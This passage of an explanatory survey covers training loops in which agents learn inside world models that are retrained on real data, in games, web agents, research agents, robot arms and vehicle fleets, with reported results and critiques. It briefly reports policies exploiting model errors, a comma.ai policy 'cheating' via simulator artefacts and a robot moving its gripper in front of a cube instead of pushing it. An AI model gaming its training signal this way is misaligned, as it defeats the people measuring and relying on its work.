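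In *Freeway*, the player moves a chicken across a busy road and scores only when it reaches the far side. Cars keep knocking back a player that moves at random, so early data contain few or no crossings. In one configuration, five runs averaged 20.3 points with a standard deviation of 18.5, consistent with three runs scoring about 34 and two scoring zero. One final policy moved the chicken to the second lane and left it there until a car hit it. Kaiser and colleagues conjecture that in the failed runs the policy lost its randomness too early. The data then covered only the near side of the road, and the model made errors about the rest, where the chicken might disappear.

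In that run, a neural network seems to have reached a self-confirming equilibrium, although the researchers did not check whether the model was accurate in the lanes the chicken did visit.

### Simulated robots

Janner and colleagues refit their model much more often, after every 1,000 real steps, for a total of 15 refits on the pendulum-balancing task and 400 on the running-cheetah task. The model was an ensemble of seven networks. For every real step, the algorithm generated 400 short imagined rollouts and updated the policy 20 to 40 times. On the hopping task, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from one step to 15 over the rounds, but keeping them at one step throughout preserved much of the benefit.

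The hopper learned its task in 14 minutes of simulated time, and a two-legged walker took 40. Unlike SimPLe, the method kept up with the best model-free methods in longer training. As a check, the researchers ran the same learning algorithm on real data alone, with the same number of updates per step. The algorithm learned slightly faster than usual but did not match the version that used the model.

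They also report that the model's predicted returns tended to be too low across all the tasks. The same kind of error kept the delivery robot off route B, but the final scores suggest that it did little harm in these tasks.

### Dreamer

The Dreamer agents from earlier sections retrain their world models continuously rather than in separate rounds. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, train DreamerV3's world model, value network and policy simultaneously on stored experience while the agent continues to act. The policy trains on imagined rollouts of about 16 steps that start from recorded situations, and the value network estimates the return beyond them.

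With one set of hyperparameters, DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks. It was also the first agent to collect diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* from scratch, without human data, and it did so within 100 million steps. Collecting a diamond requires first making a long series of tools, and the other algorithms in the comparison got no further than the iron pickaxe. Larger versions of DreamerV3 scored higher and needed less real data.

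DreamerV3 explores through a small bonus for randomness in its actions rather than the exploration rewards described earlier. The algorithm scales large returns down to a standard range but does not scale small ones up. The bonus therefore dominates while the agent has found almost no reward, which keeps its actions varied, and matters less once the agent finds large rewards. This directly addresses the early loss of randomness that Kaiser and colleagues suspected in *Freeway*, but it will not lead an agent to distant places that random actions never reach.

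A later agent, Dreamer 4, obtained diamonds without a feedback loop. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), a two-billion-parameter world model learned from a fixed set of recordings, and the policy then trained inside the model without ever interacting with the game. This policy beat ones that only imitated recorded behaviour. The recordings supplied the coverage that DreamerV3 had to get by exploring, much as expert data do in Ross and Bagnell's theorem.

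### Web agents

In software tasks, the world model can be a language model that predicts what a program or website will return. *WebEvolver* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, for both the agent and the world model. The world model receives the current page as a structured list of elements and an action such as a click, then writes out the next page. The agent tries 1,516 tasks on live websites, and the original Llama model judges which attempts succeeded. The agent and the world model then train on the successful attempts, and the improved agent tries the tasks again.

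The table gives the world model's prediction score, as judged by GPT-4o, and the agent's success rate on two sets of test tasks. All figures are percentages.

| Stage | World model's score | Success, 473 tasks | Success, 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.8 | 33.0 | 18.9 |
| Round 1 | 43.2 | 38.7 | 15.1 |
| Round 2 | 51.8 | 38.2 | 17.0 |
| Round 3 | not reported | 38.7 | 17.0 |
| Imagined attempts added | not reported | 42.5 | 22.6 |

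The world model kept improving after the agent stopped improving. Fang and colleagues attribute the agent's plateau to limited exploration, because it increasingly repeats familiar routes through websites. Most of the world model's progress was on short predictions. Between the first and second refits, its score one step ahead rose from 50.5 to 72.9, while its score three steps ahead fell from 46.3 to 45.3.

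To get past the plateau, the researchers used the world model to simulate websites while the agent attempted tasks it had failed on the real ones. They kept the simulated attempts that the Llama model judged successful and trained a new agent on these and the real data. Averaged over two runs, its success rate on the larger test set was about 4 points higher, or about 18 more tasks. Training on simulated attempts produced without a world model gave 39.0%, almost no gain.

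WebEvolver retrains its world model on data from the agent's own loop, but the agent that trained on imagined pages does not return to the web to collect data for another world model. It is therefore unknown whether the improvement would continue or level off again. The training set, as Fang and colleagues define it, also contains only attempts judged successful, which gives the world model few examples of what happens after a wrong click.

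Fang and colleagues argue that invented pages do little harm, because the agent is learning which action to take, not what the page will contain. One of their examples partly supports this. In a task to find the most popular machine-learning projects on GitHub, the world model produced the correct sorting menu, although its training data had never shown anyone opening it. It then put a project with 1,500 stars at the top of the list, when the real leader had 48,900. The agent's steps were correct, but a judge that sees only the imagined page can't detect that the answer is wrong.

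The world model helped more when the agent used it to look ahead during the test. The agent proposed up to three actions, the world model predicted the outcome of each, and GPT-4o scored the predicted outcomes. Looking two steps ahead raised success on the larger set from 42.5% to 51.4%. A third step added little, which fits the model's weak predictions at that distance.

### One language model that predicts and acts

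*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains a single language model to predict the environment and to act in it. It tests the model on ALFWorld, a text-based game of household chores, and on τ²-Bench, in which the agent uses software tools to help a customer.

1. The untrained model attempts each training task several times.
2. For each action it took, it reasons about the situation and predicts what the environment will return.
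3. It earns a reward of 1 if its prediction is close in meaning to the real response, according to a separate, fixed model that compares texts, and 0 otherwise.
4. The model then trains on the tasks themselves, with success as the reward.

| Training | ALFWorld (% solved) | τ²-Bench (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Copying the real responses word for word | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| Steps 1 to 3 | 32.6 | 38.8 |
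| Step 4 only | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| All four steps | 87.9 | 43.7 |

A control trained on the same data but rewarded only for correct formatting scored 15.1 on ALFWorld, so most of the gain from the first three steps came from learning to predict.

The starting model collects the prediction data once and the agent never trains in imagined rollouts, so the method is not a feedback loop. Its results still show what can go wrong in a loop's first round, when the agent performs poorly. On ALFWorld, 43.2% of the untrained model's actions were invalid. The method normally discards most of the examples that are easy to predict. Without this filter, the score fell from 32.6 to 2.9, which is worse than with no training. When the researchers used scripted attempts with no invalid actions, removing the filter no longer caused a large drop. They call the failure "model collapse", but it happened within a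 single training run, not over generations.

In τ²-Bench, another language model plays the customer, so some of the "real" responses come from a learned model. That model is fixed, like the frozen labeller described earlier.

### Research agents

When an agent does machine-learning research, running the real environment takes a lot of compute because each proposed solution has to train a model on a GPU. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) replaced most of these runs with predictions. Its agents write solutions to Kaggle data-science competitions, and the world model, a language model of the same size as the agent, reads each solution and predicts its score. Because it predicts only one number per solution, it resembles the search model in *Stable but Wrong* more than a simulator that an agent moves around in.

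For about 10% of the groups of solutions, the researchers also run the code and use the real scores in two ways. First, they fit a curve that converts predicted scores into real ones and update it at every training step. Second, they give the real scores extra weight, which rises when the corrected predictions become less accurate. By their formula, the real runs start with about 18% of the total weight, and this share rises to about 36% if the typical prediction error later doubles.

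The table shows results for the larger of two agents, which has nine billion parameters. Scores are percentiles on the competitions' human leaderboards, averaged over competitions the agent had not trained on.

| Rewards during training | GPU-hours | MLE-Dojo | DSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | none | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| Real runs only | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Predictions only | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
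| Predictions and some real runs, uncorrected | not reported | 16.8 | 29.5 |
| Predictions and some real runs, corrected | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

Predicted rewards alone gave most of the improvement with less than a third of the computation. Yang and colleagues prove that a lasting bias in the predictions limits how good the agent can become, however long it trains, and that their correction loosens this limit as real scores accumulate. An agent trained with some real runs but no correction still performed worse than one trained only on real runs.

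The corrected version also beat training on real runs alone by 1.2 to 3.1 points, at both agent sizes and on both benchmarks. The theory does not predict this, since real scores have no prediction error to remove. The main table does not show how much results varied between training runs, so it is safer to conclude that the corrected version performs about as well at a third of the cost.

Training updates the curve but not the world model. Because the curve always rises or stays flat, it can't reverse the order of two solutions. If the model consistently scores a flashy but worse approach higher, the curve can at most make the two rewards equal, and the agent can learn which approach is better only from the groups with real runs. Refitting the world model on the scores from those runs would be the natural next step and would turn the method into a full loop.

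### Free resets and narrow tasks

In all these settings, a failed attempt does almost no harm. The chicken can be hit by cars repeatedly, and the web agent can return to the start page. Cautious data collection therefore has no advantage here, as it would where a mistake could break a machine, and the results don't show how much it would slow the loop's learning.

In games and physics simulators, using less real data is also mostly a proxy for savings in settings where real data is harder to collect. SimPLe's world model took about 32 milliseconds to produce a frame, and the game took 0.4 milliseconds. At those speeds, its 15.2 million imagined steps would take more than five days on one GPU, while the same number of steps in the game would take under two hours. The research agents are the exception, because their real environment was the slow part.

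Apart from websites, the environments in these experiments stay the same from round to round, so old data do not become misleading. Fang and colleagues ran their web experiments at roughly the same time to limit the effect of changes to the sites. Most of the agents practised on the kind of task they were later tested on, and SimPLe learned each game separately. Its 26 games were also a favourable selection, because Kaiser and colleagues kept only those in which SimPLe or Rainbow did better than random play within 100,000 steps. This excluded games where neither method's exploration found anything to learn from.

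## Results over repeated rounds on real robots

Someone has to watch a physical robot's arm during every trial in case it does damage, and someone has to put the blocks back on the table or wipe the whiteboard afterward. Loops on real robots have therefore usually run for only one or two rounds, far fewer than loops in games. They also start from models that earlier researchers trained on large collections of robot recordings.

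The policies in these loops are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output actions. The world models are video generators that predict the next frames from the current camera images and a planned sequence of arm movements.

### The VLAW algorithm

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran such a loop in *VLAW*, using a single robot arm with a gripper and three cameras. The five types of task were stacking coloured blocks, opening a book, wiping marker off a whiteboard with a tissue, scooping snacks into a bowl and drawing a circle. These tasks involve frequent contact or soft objects, which conventional simulators handle badly.

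The policy was $\pi_{0.5}$, a widely used vision-language-action model, which the researchers first fine-tuned on 25 expert demonstrations per task type. The world model was Ctrl-World, which its developers had trained on DROID, a large public dataset of recordings from the same kind of robot. One round runs as follows:

1. The policy attempts each type of task 50 times on the real robot, and the researchers mark each trial as a success or failure when they reset the scene.
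2. The world model trains for 50,000 steps on all the real trials so far, mixed with the original DROID data.
3. The policy acts in the refitted world model, starting from recorded real frames, and generates 500 imagined trials per task type.
4. A reward model, which is a vision-language model, looks at each imagined video and judges whether the robot completed the task.
5. The policy trains on the imagined trials that passed and on the real successes.

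The researchers ran two rounds, for a total of 500 real trials and 5,000 imagined ones. The DROID data in step 2 keep the world model from overfitting to a few hundred trials.

The researchers trained the reward model on the real success labels in the first round and kept it fixed after that, so it could not drift along with the policy. When it answered only yes or no, it marked too many failures as successes, including 8 of the 18 failures in a set of 40 videos that the researchers had labelled by hand. They therefore accepted a trial only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false successes.

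The policy update is imitation. The policy learns to reproduce the actions in successful trials and ignores the failed ones. Most reinforcement learning methods need to know how probable each action was, and $\pi_{0.5}$ does not supply this. Guo and colleagues show that their update approximates a more familiar one, which improves the policy while keeping it close to the old one:

$$\pi^{\star}(a\mid o)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid o)\,\exp\!\big(A(o,a)/\beta\big).$$

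Here $A(o,a)$ is how much better action $a$ is than the old policy's average when the robot observes $o$, and $\beta$ controls how far the policy may move. If failure carries a very large penalty, the exponential factor drops to zero for actions that led to failure. An action with probability zero stays at zero, as in the planning update for active inference. VLAW therefore makes the robot's existing good attempts more frequent, but new ones can come only from the natural variation between attempts.

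### What the imagined trials added

As a baseline, the researchers trained the same policy on only its real successes, with the same number of real trials. The table gives the percentage of successful trials on the real robot, from 50 trials per task type.

| Method | Stacking | Wiping | Book | Scooping | Drawing | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 62 | 46 | 56 | 44 | 22 | 46.0 |
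| Real successes only, round 1 | 80 | 62 | 72 | 64 | 46 | 64.8 |
| Real successes only, round 2 | 88 | 76 | 82 | 74 | 56 | 75.2 |
| VLAW, round 1 | 80 | 72 | 80 | 72 | 68 | 74.4 |
| VLAW, round 2 | 92 | 86 | 86 | 92 | 78 | 86.8 |

Guo and colleagues report a gain of 39.2 points over the base policy in their abstract, but their per-task results come to 40.8. Copying real successes accounts for 29.2 of the 40.8 points. The imagined trials account for the other 11.6, matching the gain the researchers attribute to them.

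VLAW did about as well after one round (74.4%) as the baseline did after two (75.2%), so the imagined trials saved roughly one round of real data collection, or 250 trials with their resets. The researchers still needed real trials to ground the world model and to supply successes for the policy. On the drawing task, performance fell when they halved the number of imagined trials, and also when they left the real successes out of the policy's training.

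In the second round, imagined trials added 22 points on drawing and 18 on scooping, but only 4 each on stacking and opening books, a difference of two trials out of 50 per task. Over all 250 trials per method, the standard error of the difference in means is about 3.5 points, so chance variation between trials is unlikely to explain the whole 11.6-point difference. Repeating the entire procedure might still give a different figure, and the researchers don't report a second run.

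### False successes from expert data

In the paper's most informative measurement, the researchers tested the world models on 50 short clips of the real robot interacting with an object, 30 ending in success and 20 in failure. They gave each model the recorded actions and the same starting frame, then compared the predicted outcome with the real one.

| Data used to fine-tune the world model | Real successes predicted as successes | Real failures predicted as successes |
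|---|---|---|
| Expert trials | 28 of 30 | 11 of 20 |
| Expert trials and the policy's own trials | 26 of 30 | 1 of 20 |

The model trained only on expert trials predicted success for more than half of the trials that failed, because its training data contained few failures. An expert who reaches for a scoop nearly always picks it up, so the recordings show many scoops rising with the gripper and very few slipping out of it. A model trained on them can predict a successful pickup without closely tracking whether the gripper is in the right place. More expert demonstrations would mostly add more examples of success.

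Adding the policy's own trials to the world model's training data cut false successes from 11 to 1 but improved pixel accuracy only modestly, from 19.9 to 21.8 decibels on a standard scale. Guo and colleagues don't specify whether the clips used to measure these gains were already in the retraining data, so the improvement on new trials may be smaller.

The error was optimistic, so the ordinary loop could correct it. The refitted model also made four mistakes on real successes, compared with two before. These numbers are too small to establish a trend, but pessimistic errors are harder to remove because VLAW discards imagined failures. If the model wrongly shows a good grasp failing, that grasp can enter the policy's training data only when the real robot happens to succeed with it.

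### World-VLA-Loop

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *World-VLA-Loop*, reached a similar conclusion about failures and collected them on purpose. Their dataset combines successes with near-successes, in which the robot narrowly fails the task. For the real tasks, they recorded roughly 50 of each, partly by steering the arm by hand and partly by letting the policy act. On one real task, leaving out the near-successes reduced the share of test videos in which the world model predicted the right outcome from 90% to 54%.

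The world model has an extra output that predicts success directly from the generator's internal representation, so the loop needs no separate reward model. Reinforcement learning trains the policy inside the world model by comparing imagined attempts in groups of eight. The trained policy then runs on the real robot, and its successes and near-successes go into the dataset for the next round.

The researchers tested two rounds on two real tasks, placing a cup on a plate and pushing a cube into a dustpan, and measured each success rate over 30 trials. On the cup task, success rose from 13.3% to 36.7% and then to 50.0%. On the cube task, it rose from 26.7% to 40.0% and then to 53.3%.

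In each round, both models restart from earlier checkpoints, so only the dataset carries over. The second round is therefore a fairly clean test of whether new data produce a better training environment. But the evidence for improvement in that round is thin, since successes across both tasks rose only from 23 to 31 out of 60, or about one and a half standard errors. The improvement over both rounds, from 12 to 31, is much harder to attribute to chance.

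Liu and colleagues also saw the loop correct a case of model exploitation. The first-round policy learned to move the gripper in front of the cube instead of pushing it properly, because the world model did not represent that situation accurately. After trials of this behaviour were added to the dataset, the retrained model represented the situation better, and the policy trained in that model pushed the cube more precisely.

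### Rollback

In the third loop, *Rollback* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran a two-armed robot, trained the policy and repeatedly refit the world model at the same time for about eight hours, instead of in separate rounds. The researchers trained a separate policy for each of three tasks: pulling blocks out of a wooden tower, tossing a ball into a bucket, and playing a tabletop version of curling against a human opponent.

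The method exploits something a learned simulator can do and a physical robot can't, which is to return to exactly the same moment. The algorithm picks a point in a recorded trial, tries several different actions from there in the world model, and continues each one until it succeeds or runs out of time. A tree search directs more of the simulation towards promising branches. The success rate among the continuations of an action becomes its value, and the algorithm grades it against the best alternative from the same point:

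$$b_i = \min\Big(5,\; 1+\Big\lfloor 5\,\frac{\hat q_i}{\hat q_{\max}}\Big\rfloor\Big).$$

If one action leads to success in two out of three continuations and another in one out of three, the first gets a grade of 5 and the second a grade of 3. The policy trains on actions together with their grades, and the robot then runs the policy conditioned on grade 5.

Each refit adds the latest real trials, successful or not, to all the earlier ones. It then adjusts a small set of extra parameters for 400 steps instead of retraining the whole network, and runs another 100 steps to keep the model fast enough for the search. The experiment used one robot and 48 GPUs, 40 of them for imagined trials.

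To isolate the effect of refitting, the researchers repeated the experiment with a world model frozen after its initial training on each task. The table gives success rates on real robots, in percent, from 150 trials on the tower, 90 on the ball and 135 on curling.

| Method | Tower | Ball | Curling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 56.0 | 25.6 | 51.1 |
| Rollback, frozen world model | 64.7 | 26.7 | 52.6 |
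| Rollback, refitted world model | 69.3 | 40.0 | 64.4 |

With a frozen model, eight hours of search brought almost no improvement on the ball and curling tasks. Refitting the model added 13.3 points on the ball task and 11.9 on curling, each about two standard errors. It added 4.7 points on the tower, which is within the range of chance. This comparison is the most direct test of retraining on real robots, because everything else in the loop stayed the same.

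The researchers also replayed recorded curling shots in both models. The average pixel error was 19.5 for the frozen model and 13.0 for the refitted one. In one shot, the frozen model showed a stone in the target area while the real stone was still on its way, an error that could change the score and therefore the action's grade. The refitted model had trained on these recordings, so its lower error shows that it learned them but doesn't measure how well it predicts new shots.

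### Which other methods refit the world model

The three loops differ in what carries over from one refit to the next.

| Loop | World model's training data | Policy's training | Length | Real success, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAW | All real trials and the base dataset | Imitates real and imagined successes | 2 rounds | 46.0% to 86.8%, mean of 5 task types |
| World-VLA-Loop | All successes and near-successes, from a restarted model | Reinforcement learning in the model, from a restarted policy | 2 rounds | 20.0% to 51.7%, mean of 2 tasks |
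| Rollback | All real trials, by frequent small updates | Graded actions from tree search, and real trials | About 8 hours | 44.2% to 57.9%, mean of 3 tasks |

The final column doesn't rank the methods, because the tasks, robots and starting policies are all different.

WoVR, by Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), is a similar method. According to Luo, Zhang and colleagues, it starts its imagined rollouts from selected key frames and updates the world model and the policy together. Liu and colleagues say that it relies on a separate reward model, as VLAW does.

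RISE and WMPO also train robot policies in a learned world model, but they are not clear examples of the loop. In the same survey of related work, Luo, Zhang and colleagues say that WoVR and World-Gymnast update the world model on real experience, but they don't mention retraining it in RISE or WMPO. They describe RISE as combining a world model with a learned estimate of task progress, and WMPO as optimising a policy through interaction with a learned model.

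Luo, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt RISE on their own world model and ran it on the three tasks, where it reached 58.7%, 28.9% and 52.6%. On the ball and curling tasks, these results are close to those of their own method with a frozen world model. Because the developers of a competing method produced these figures, they are weak evidence of how well the original RISE performs. The two methods also differ in how the policy learns from imagined trials, so the frozen-model experiment is better evidence for refitting.

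### A reproduction that got worse

Chen, Liu and colleagues reported that a policy got worse when they followed VLAW's procedure (*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, August 2026). They used the same base world model as VLAW, Ctrl-World, but a different policy, which they tested on a simulated task of rotating an object that carries a QR code. They trained both the world model and the policy in every round. Over 100 test episodes at each stage, the success rate fell from 59% at the start to 46% after the first round and 14% after the second.

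The imagined trials had two faults. Some contained visual errors, such as distorted arms or disappearing grippers, which a reward model could wrongly score as progress. Others looked plausible but did not match the robot's actions. In one bin-emptying example, the world model generated a video of the robot lifting a cup and pouring out its contents, but when the researchers replayed the same policy actions in the simulator, the robot failed to pick up the cup.

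This fault is especially harmful when the policy learns by imitation. The video shows a success, so the reward model accepts it, and the policy trains to repeat the actions that missed the cup. A stricter reward model doesn't help, because the current one already scores the video correctly. The error is that the video doesn't match the actions.

The table shows how the damage could grow from round to round. It gives the share of kept trials whose actions would actually fail, assuming the world model makes the same errors as VLAW's did on the 50 clips and a perfect reward model keeps every imagined trial that shows a success.

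| Policy's real success rate | World model fitted to expert trials | World model also fitted to the policy's trials |
|---|---|---|
| 59% | 29% | 4% |
| 46% | 41% | 6% |
| 14% | 78% | 26% |

A weaker policy produces more failures for the world model to turn into false successes, so its next training set is worse, which can weaken it further. A policy that improves gets cleaner data every round. The loop can therefore improve or degrade the policy, depending on how often the world model mistakes failure for success. The calculation uses error rates from short clips on other tasks, and Chen, Liu and colleagues did not report this rate for their own reproduction, so it shows how such a decline can reinforce itself but doesn't prove that theirs did.

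Several other differences could have contributed. Ctrl-World learned from recordings of one real arm, whereas the simulated environment, RoboTwin, was built for two-armed robots. The policy and its training objective also differed. Chen, Liu and colleagues support their diagnosis with examples but did not rerun the failing task with the faults removed. The result therefore doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues' gains on real tasks, but it shows that Guo and colleagues' procedure can fail badly in another setting.

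### Testing whether the model follows actions

To measure the problem, Chen, Liu and colleagues built a test called WorldEcho, with 1,750 action sequences across 50 simulated tasks. The sequences are expert actions, slightly altered expert actions, expert actions replayed from a different starting position, the actions of a learned policy, and feasible movements sampled from the robot's full range. The simulator runs every sequence to find the true outcome. A separate model estimates the gripper's path in the generated video, which is compared with the true path. Videos with serious visual faults receive a fixed penalty.

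All six world models trained only on expert trials did worse on the non-expert sequences. Their error, which measures path differences in metres, rose by 0.022 to 0.048. Training on a wider range of actions reduced the overall error for all six, for example from 0.038 to 0.029 for Ctrl-World. This agrees with the real-robot results of Guo and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, and covers more kinds of action than a policy's own failures.

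The researchers' own world model, WorldSync, trains on this wider range of actions with two additional objectives. One requires the network's internal features to contain enough information to recover how the arms will move. The other uses pairs of recordings that begin in the same situation but continue with different actions, and trains the model to make the difference between its two predictions match the difference between the real outcomes. On ten simulated tasks, wider data alone reduced the error from 0.035 to 0.026, and adding both objectives reduced it to 0.019. Both objectives penalise a model that generates the usual ending whatever the robot does, and neither directly rewards better-looking video.

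They also changed VLAW's filter so that each imagined trial has to pass two checks. The first uses a reward model to score progress on the task. The second reconstructs the arm's rotation from the commanded actions and compares it with the rotation visible in the video. Of 3,000 imagined trials in the first round of a simulated bin-emptying task, 1,114 passed the progress check and 553 passed both. In the second round, 1,088 passed the progress check and 365 passed both. The rotation check rejected about half of the trials that passed the progress check in the first round and about two-thirds in the second.

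That check scores a trial by its rotation error minus the distance between where its gripper closes and where the expert's gripper closed. A trial can therefore pass with a larger rotation error if its gripper closes further from the expert's position. Chen, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the check does not limit the two quantities separately.

With both filters in place, the researchers compared WorldSync with an expert-trained Ctrl-World in the same loop. The table gives success rates in percent, from 100 trials of the simulated task and 25 of each real-robot task.

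| Task | Rounds | Starting policy | Loop with Ctrl-World | Loop with WorldSync |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emptying a bin (simulated) | 2 | 52 | 57 | 65 |
| Stacking cups | 2 | 48 | 56 | 68 |
| Packing a box | 1 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Moving bread | 1 | 76 | 84 | 96 |
| Collecting pens | 1 | 72 | 64 | 88 |

Across the four real tasks, the loop with Ctrl-World raised the average success rate from 59% to 61%, but it made the policy worse on the pen task despite the filters. The loop with WorldSync reached 78%. The difference between the two loops is 17 successes in 100 trials, which is more than two standard errors, although the gap on any one task is only three to six trials.

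The comparison doesn't show which part of the remedy mattered. WorldSync had trained on a wide range of actions and Ctrl-World only on expert ones, and no loop used a Ctrl-World trained on the wider data. On the WorldEcho test, DreamDojo, another group's model trained on the wider data, scored 0.0237, almost the same as WorldSync's 0.0234. Most of the benefit for the policy may therefore come from the data, which would be the easier remedy for a designer who already has a world model.

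### Few rounds and familiar tasks

The success rates in these experiments were measured on the physical robot or in the simulator. Learned judges only select and grade the imagined trials used to train the policy. Their reliability varies with the task. World-VLA-Loop's built-in reward prediction matched the real outcome in 94% of test cases with the cup but only 78% with the cube. Rollback's judge labeled none of 40 imagined replays of failed tower trials as successes. Those replays used actions from only eight real episodes, and because all eight were failures, the test couldn't show whether the judge also misses successes.

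Two rounds are too few to show whether a loop keeps improving, levels off or gets worse. VLAW gained 28.4 points in its first round and 12.4 in its second. The smaller gain could be the start of a plateau, as with the web agents, or could reflect having less room to improve above 74%. The reproduction fell more steeply in its second round than in its first, so stopping after one round would have shown only part of its decline.

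Almost all the tests used tasks the policies had practised. $\pi_{0.5}$ is a general policy that can attempt many household tasks, and fine-tuning it on five types of task, or on one, may erode its other abilities, but none of these experiments measured that. Forgetting might first appear as losses within a single task. Rollback raised the average success rate on the tower, but success from one of the six starting positions fell from 84% to 56%, and success from one of the nine curling positions fell from 60% to 20%. With 25 and 15 trials per position, respectively, chance could explain some of this. It could also be forgetting, which would not show up in the average in any round until someone tested the old positions again.

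## Vehicle and robot fleets as the source of retraining data

Cars on public roads avoid most of the supervision and resetting that limited the laboratory loops to a few hundred trials. Their owners want to make the trips anyway, nobody has to reset the road, and in most cars the driver supervises the software for free. CleanTechnica's *Tesla's Andrej Karpathy Talks Neural Networks & Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reports that Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described spinning a "data engine loop". The company builds a dataset, trains a network, deploys it, and adds the cases the network gets wrong to the dataset.

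That loop retrains the driving software but need not include a world model. Most public information about such loops comes from the companies themselves, so it helps to ask, for each company, whether fleet data retrain a world model, whether the policy trains in it, and how often the cycle repeats. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) distinguishes world models used to train one driving policy from those used as shared infrastructure for testing and other purposes. Many company announcements do not clearly distinguish between the two.

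### From upload to redeployment

A full round in a fleet runs as follows:

1. The deployed machines run the current policy and record their sensors and actions.
2. Software on each machine, called a trigger, picks out moments worth keeping, such as a driver takeover, hard braking or a rare scene.
3. The machine uploads those clips, and the company filters and labels them.
4. The company retrains the world model and the policy on the larger dataset.
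5. The new policy drives in simulation, where automatic checks compare it with the old one.
6. If it passes, the company sends it to the fleet.

According to Merritt's (2025) summary of a talk that year, a Tesla executive said the fleet could produce 500 years of driving data per day. The cars can keep and send only a small fraction of this, so they have to select. IEEE Spectrum's *The Radical Scope of Tesla's Data Hoard* reports that cars upload short "snapshots" when they connect to Wi-Fi, and that they also try the cellular connection for snapshots triggered by a crash. The upload system is the best-corroborated part of Tesla's loop because this account relies on an outside researcher, Green.

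*System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2021), a patent application that Tesla first filed in 2018, describes one kind of trigger. According to the abstract, which Electrek reproduces, a small classifier uses an intermediate result of the car's neural network to score the sensor data, and the score helps determine whether the car transmits the data for training. Engineers can use such a trigger to look for a known weakness. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* describes Tesla's work on stop signs partly hidden by foliage, which Autopilot had trouble recognising.

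Building the trigger on the network's own features saves computation, but the trigger then can't detect anything those features don't capture. If the network computes the same features for a half-hidden stop sign as for plain leaves, no classifier that uses only those features can tell them apart, and the car uploads neither.

Another kind of trigger compares the driver's actions with those of a candidate model that runs in the background without controlling the vehicle. Tesla calls this shadow mode. A listener's summary of the company's 2019 Autonomy Day, in the online discussion *Tesla Live Stream*, describes it as a way to test a newly trained model on real roads before the next iteration, with drivers acting as labellers.

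A silent test puts nobody at risk, but it only shows what the candidate would do in situations produced by the driver's actions. If the candidate would have braked half a second later than the driver, the clip records the disagreement, but everything after it follows from the driver's braking. The clip therefore gives the world model a real transition for the driver's action and none for the candidate's.

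### A policy trained on a fleet's video

The best-documented loop belongs to comma.ai, which sells a windscreen device that runs openpilot, driver-assistance software for ordinary cars. By default the device uploads driving data, and an optional mode uploads as much as the connection allows. *openpilot 0.11* describes a two-billion-parameter world model trained on 2.5 million minutes (about 41,700 hours) of unlabelled fleet video. comma.ai trained the released driving policy on videos and plans that this model generated. *comma.ai openpilot*, an unofficial profile by kvynlim, dates the release to 17 March 2026 and puts the user base at more than 20,000.

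The policy learns by imitation instead of from rewards. The world model receives two seconds of past video and one second of future video, and fills in up to seven seconds between them at five frames per second. Since the future video shows where the recorded car ended up, the model can suggest actions that lead there from wherever the policy has steered. In training, a recent version of the policy drives inside the world model, with noise added to its controls and observations, and learns to copy the suggested actions.

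The earlier comma.ai simulator shifted and warped recorded images, so it could only simulate small changes in speed. Policies trained in it rarely saw a car speed up or slow down to a sensible speed, and they did not reliably hold reasonable speeds on highways. They also learned to "cheat" by using artefacts of the simulator. For example, the warping might reveal how far the simulated car had drifted, and a policy could steer by that instead of by the road.

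comma.ai expects that a policy smaller than its simulator won't cheat. Ha and Schmidhuber's tiny Doom policy is a counterexample, although it maximised a reward, whereas comma.ai's policy only copies suggested actions. It can still learn to copy a bad suggestion.

comma.ai has retrained its world model several times. *openpilot 0.10*, in 2025, was the first release in which a world model supervised the driving policy. Later releases enlarged the model from 500 million parameters to one billion, and then to two billion. When it first enlarged the model, the company expanded its training list from about 437,000 driving segments to 2.2 million, from 15,000 devices in 77 countries. The company retrains the world model on fleet data, trains the policy inside it, and sends new policies back to the cars that supply the video.

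The release notes don't break down how much of that video shows openpilot driving rather than a person. If people drove most of it, the world model is most accurate on human driving, and each new policy has only a small effect on the next dataset.

The evidence of improvement comes from usage data. Among people running the nightly test version, openpilot's end-to-end speed control is now more popular than its conventional adaptive cruise control. This suggests that the new policy is more pleasant to ride with, at least for volunteers testing unfinished software, but it does not measure safety. comma.ai also shows that the quality of the generated images improves with more data and more parameters, but the experiments with tabletop video found that image quality is a poor guide to a planner's regret.

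### What Waymo and Tesla have disclosed

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two loops. In the inner loop, Waymo trains its driving system, the Waymo Driver, by reinforcement learning in a simulator. In the outer loop, a model called the Critic flags poor driving in recordings from driverless cars. Waymo generates better alternatives to the flagged behaviour, trains the Driver on them, tests the result in simulation, and deploys it after a safety review. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds automatic labelling and retraining to this description.

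Neither post states how often a cycle runs or whether flagged events retrain the simulator as well as the Driver. The posts therefore explain well how the outer loop improves a policy, but only partly how it corrects a world model.

Waymo adapts one foundation model into the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic. It warns that without a discerning Critic the Driver risks "grading its own homework". But because the Critic and the Driver come from the same model, they may share blind spots, just as the networks in an ensemble can all be wrong together. Feedback from riders and communities gives the company some evidence from outside that model.

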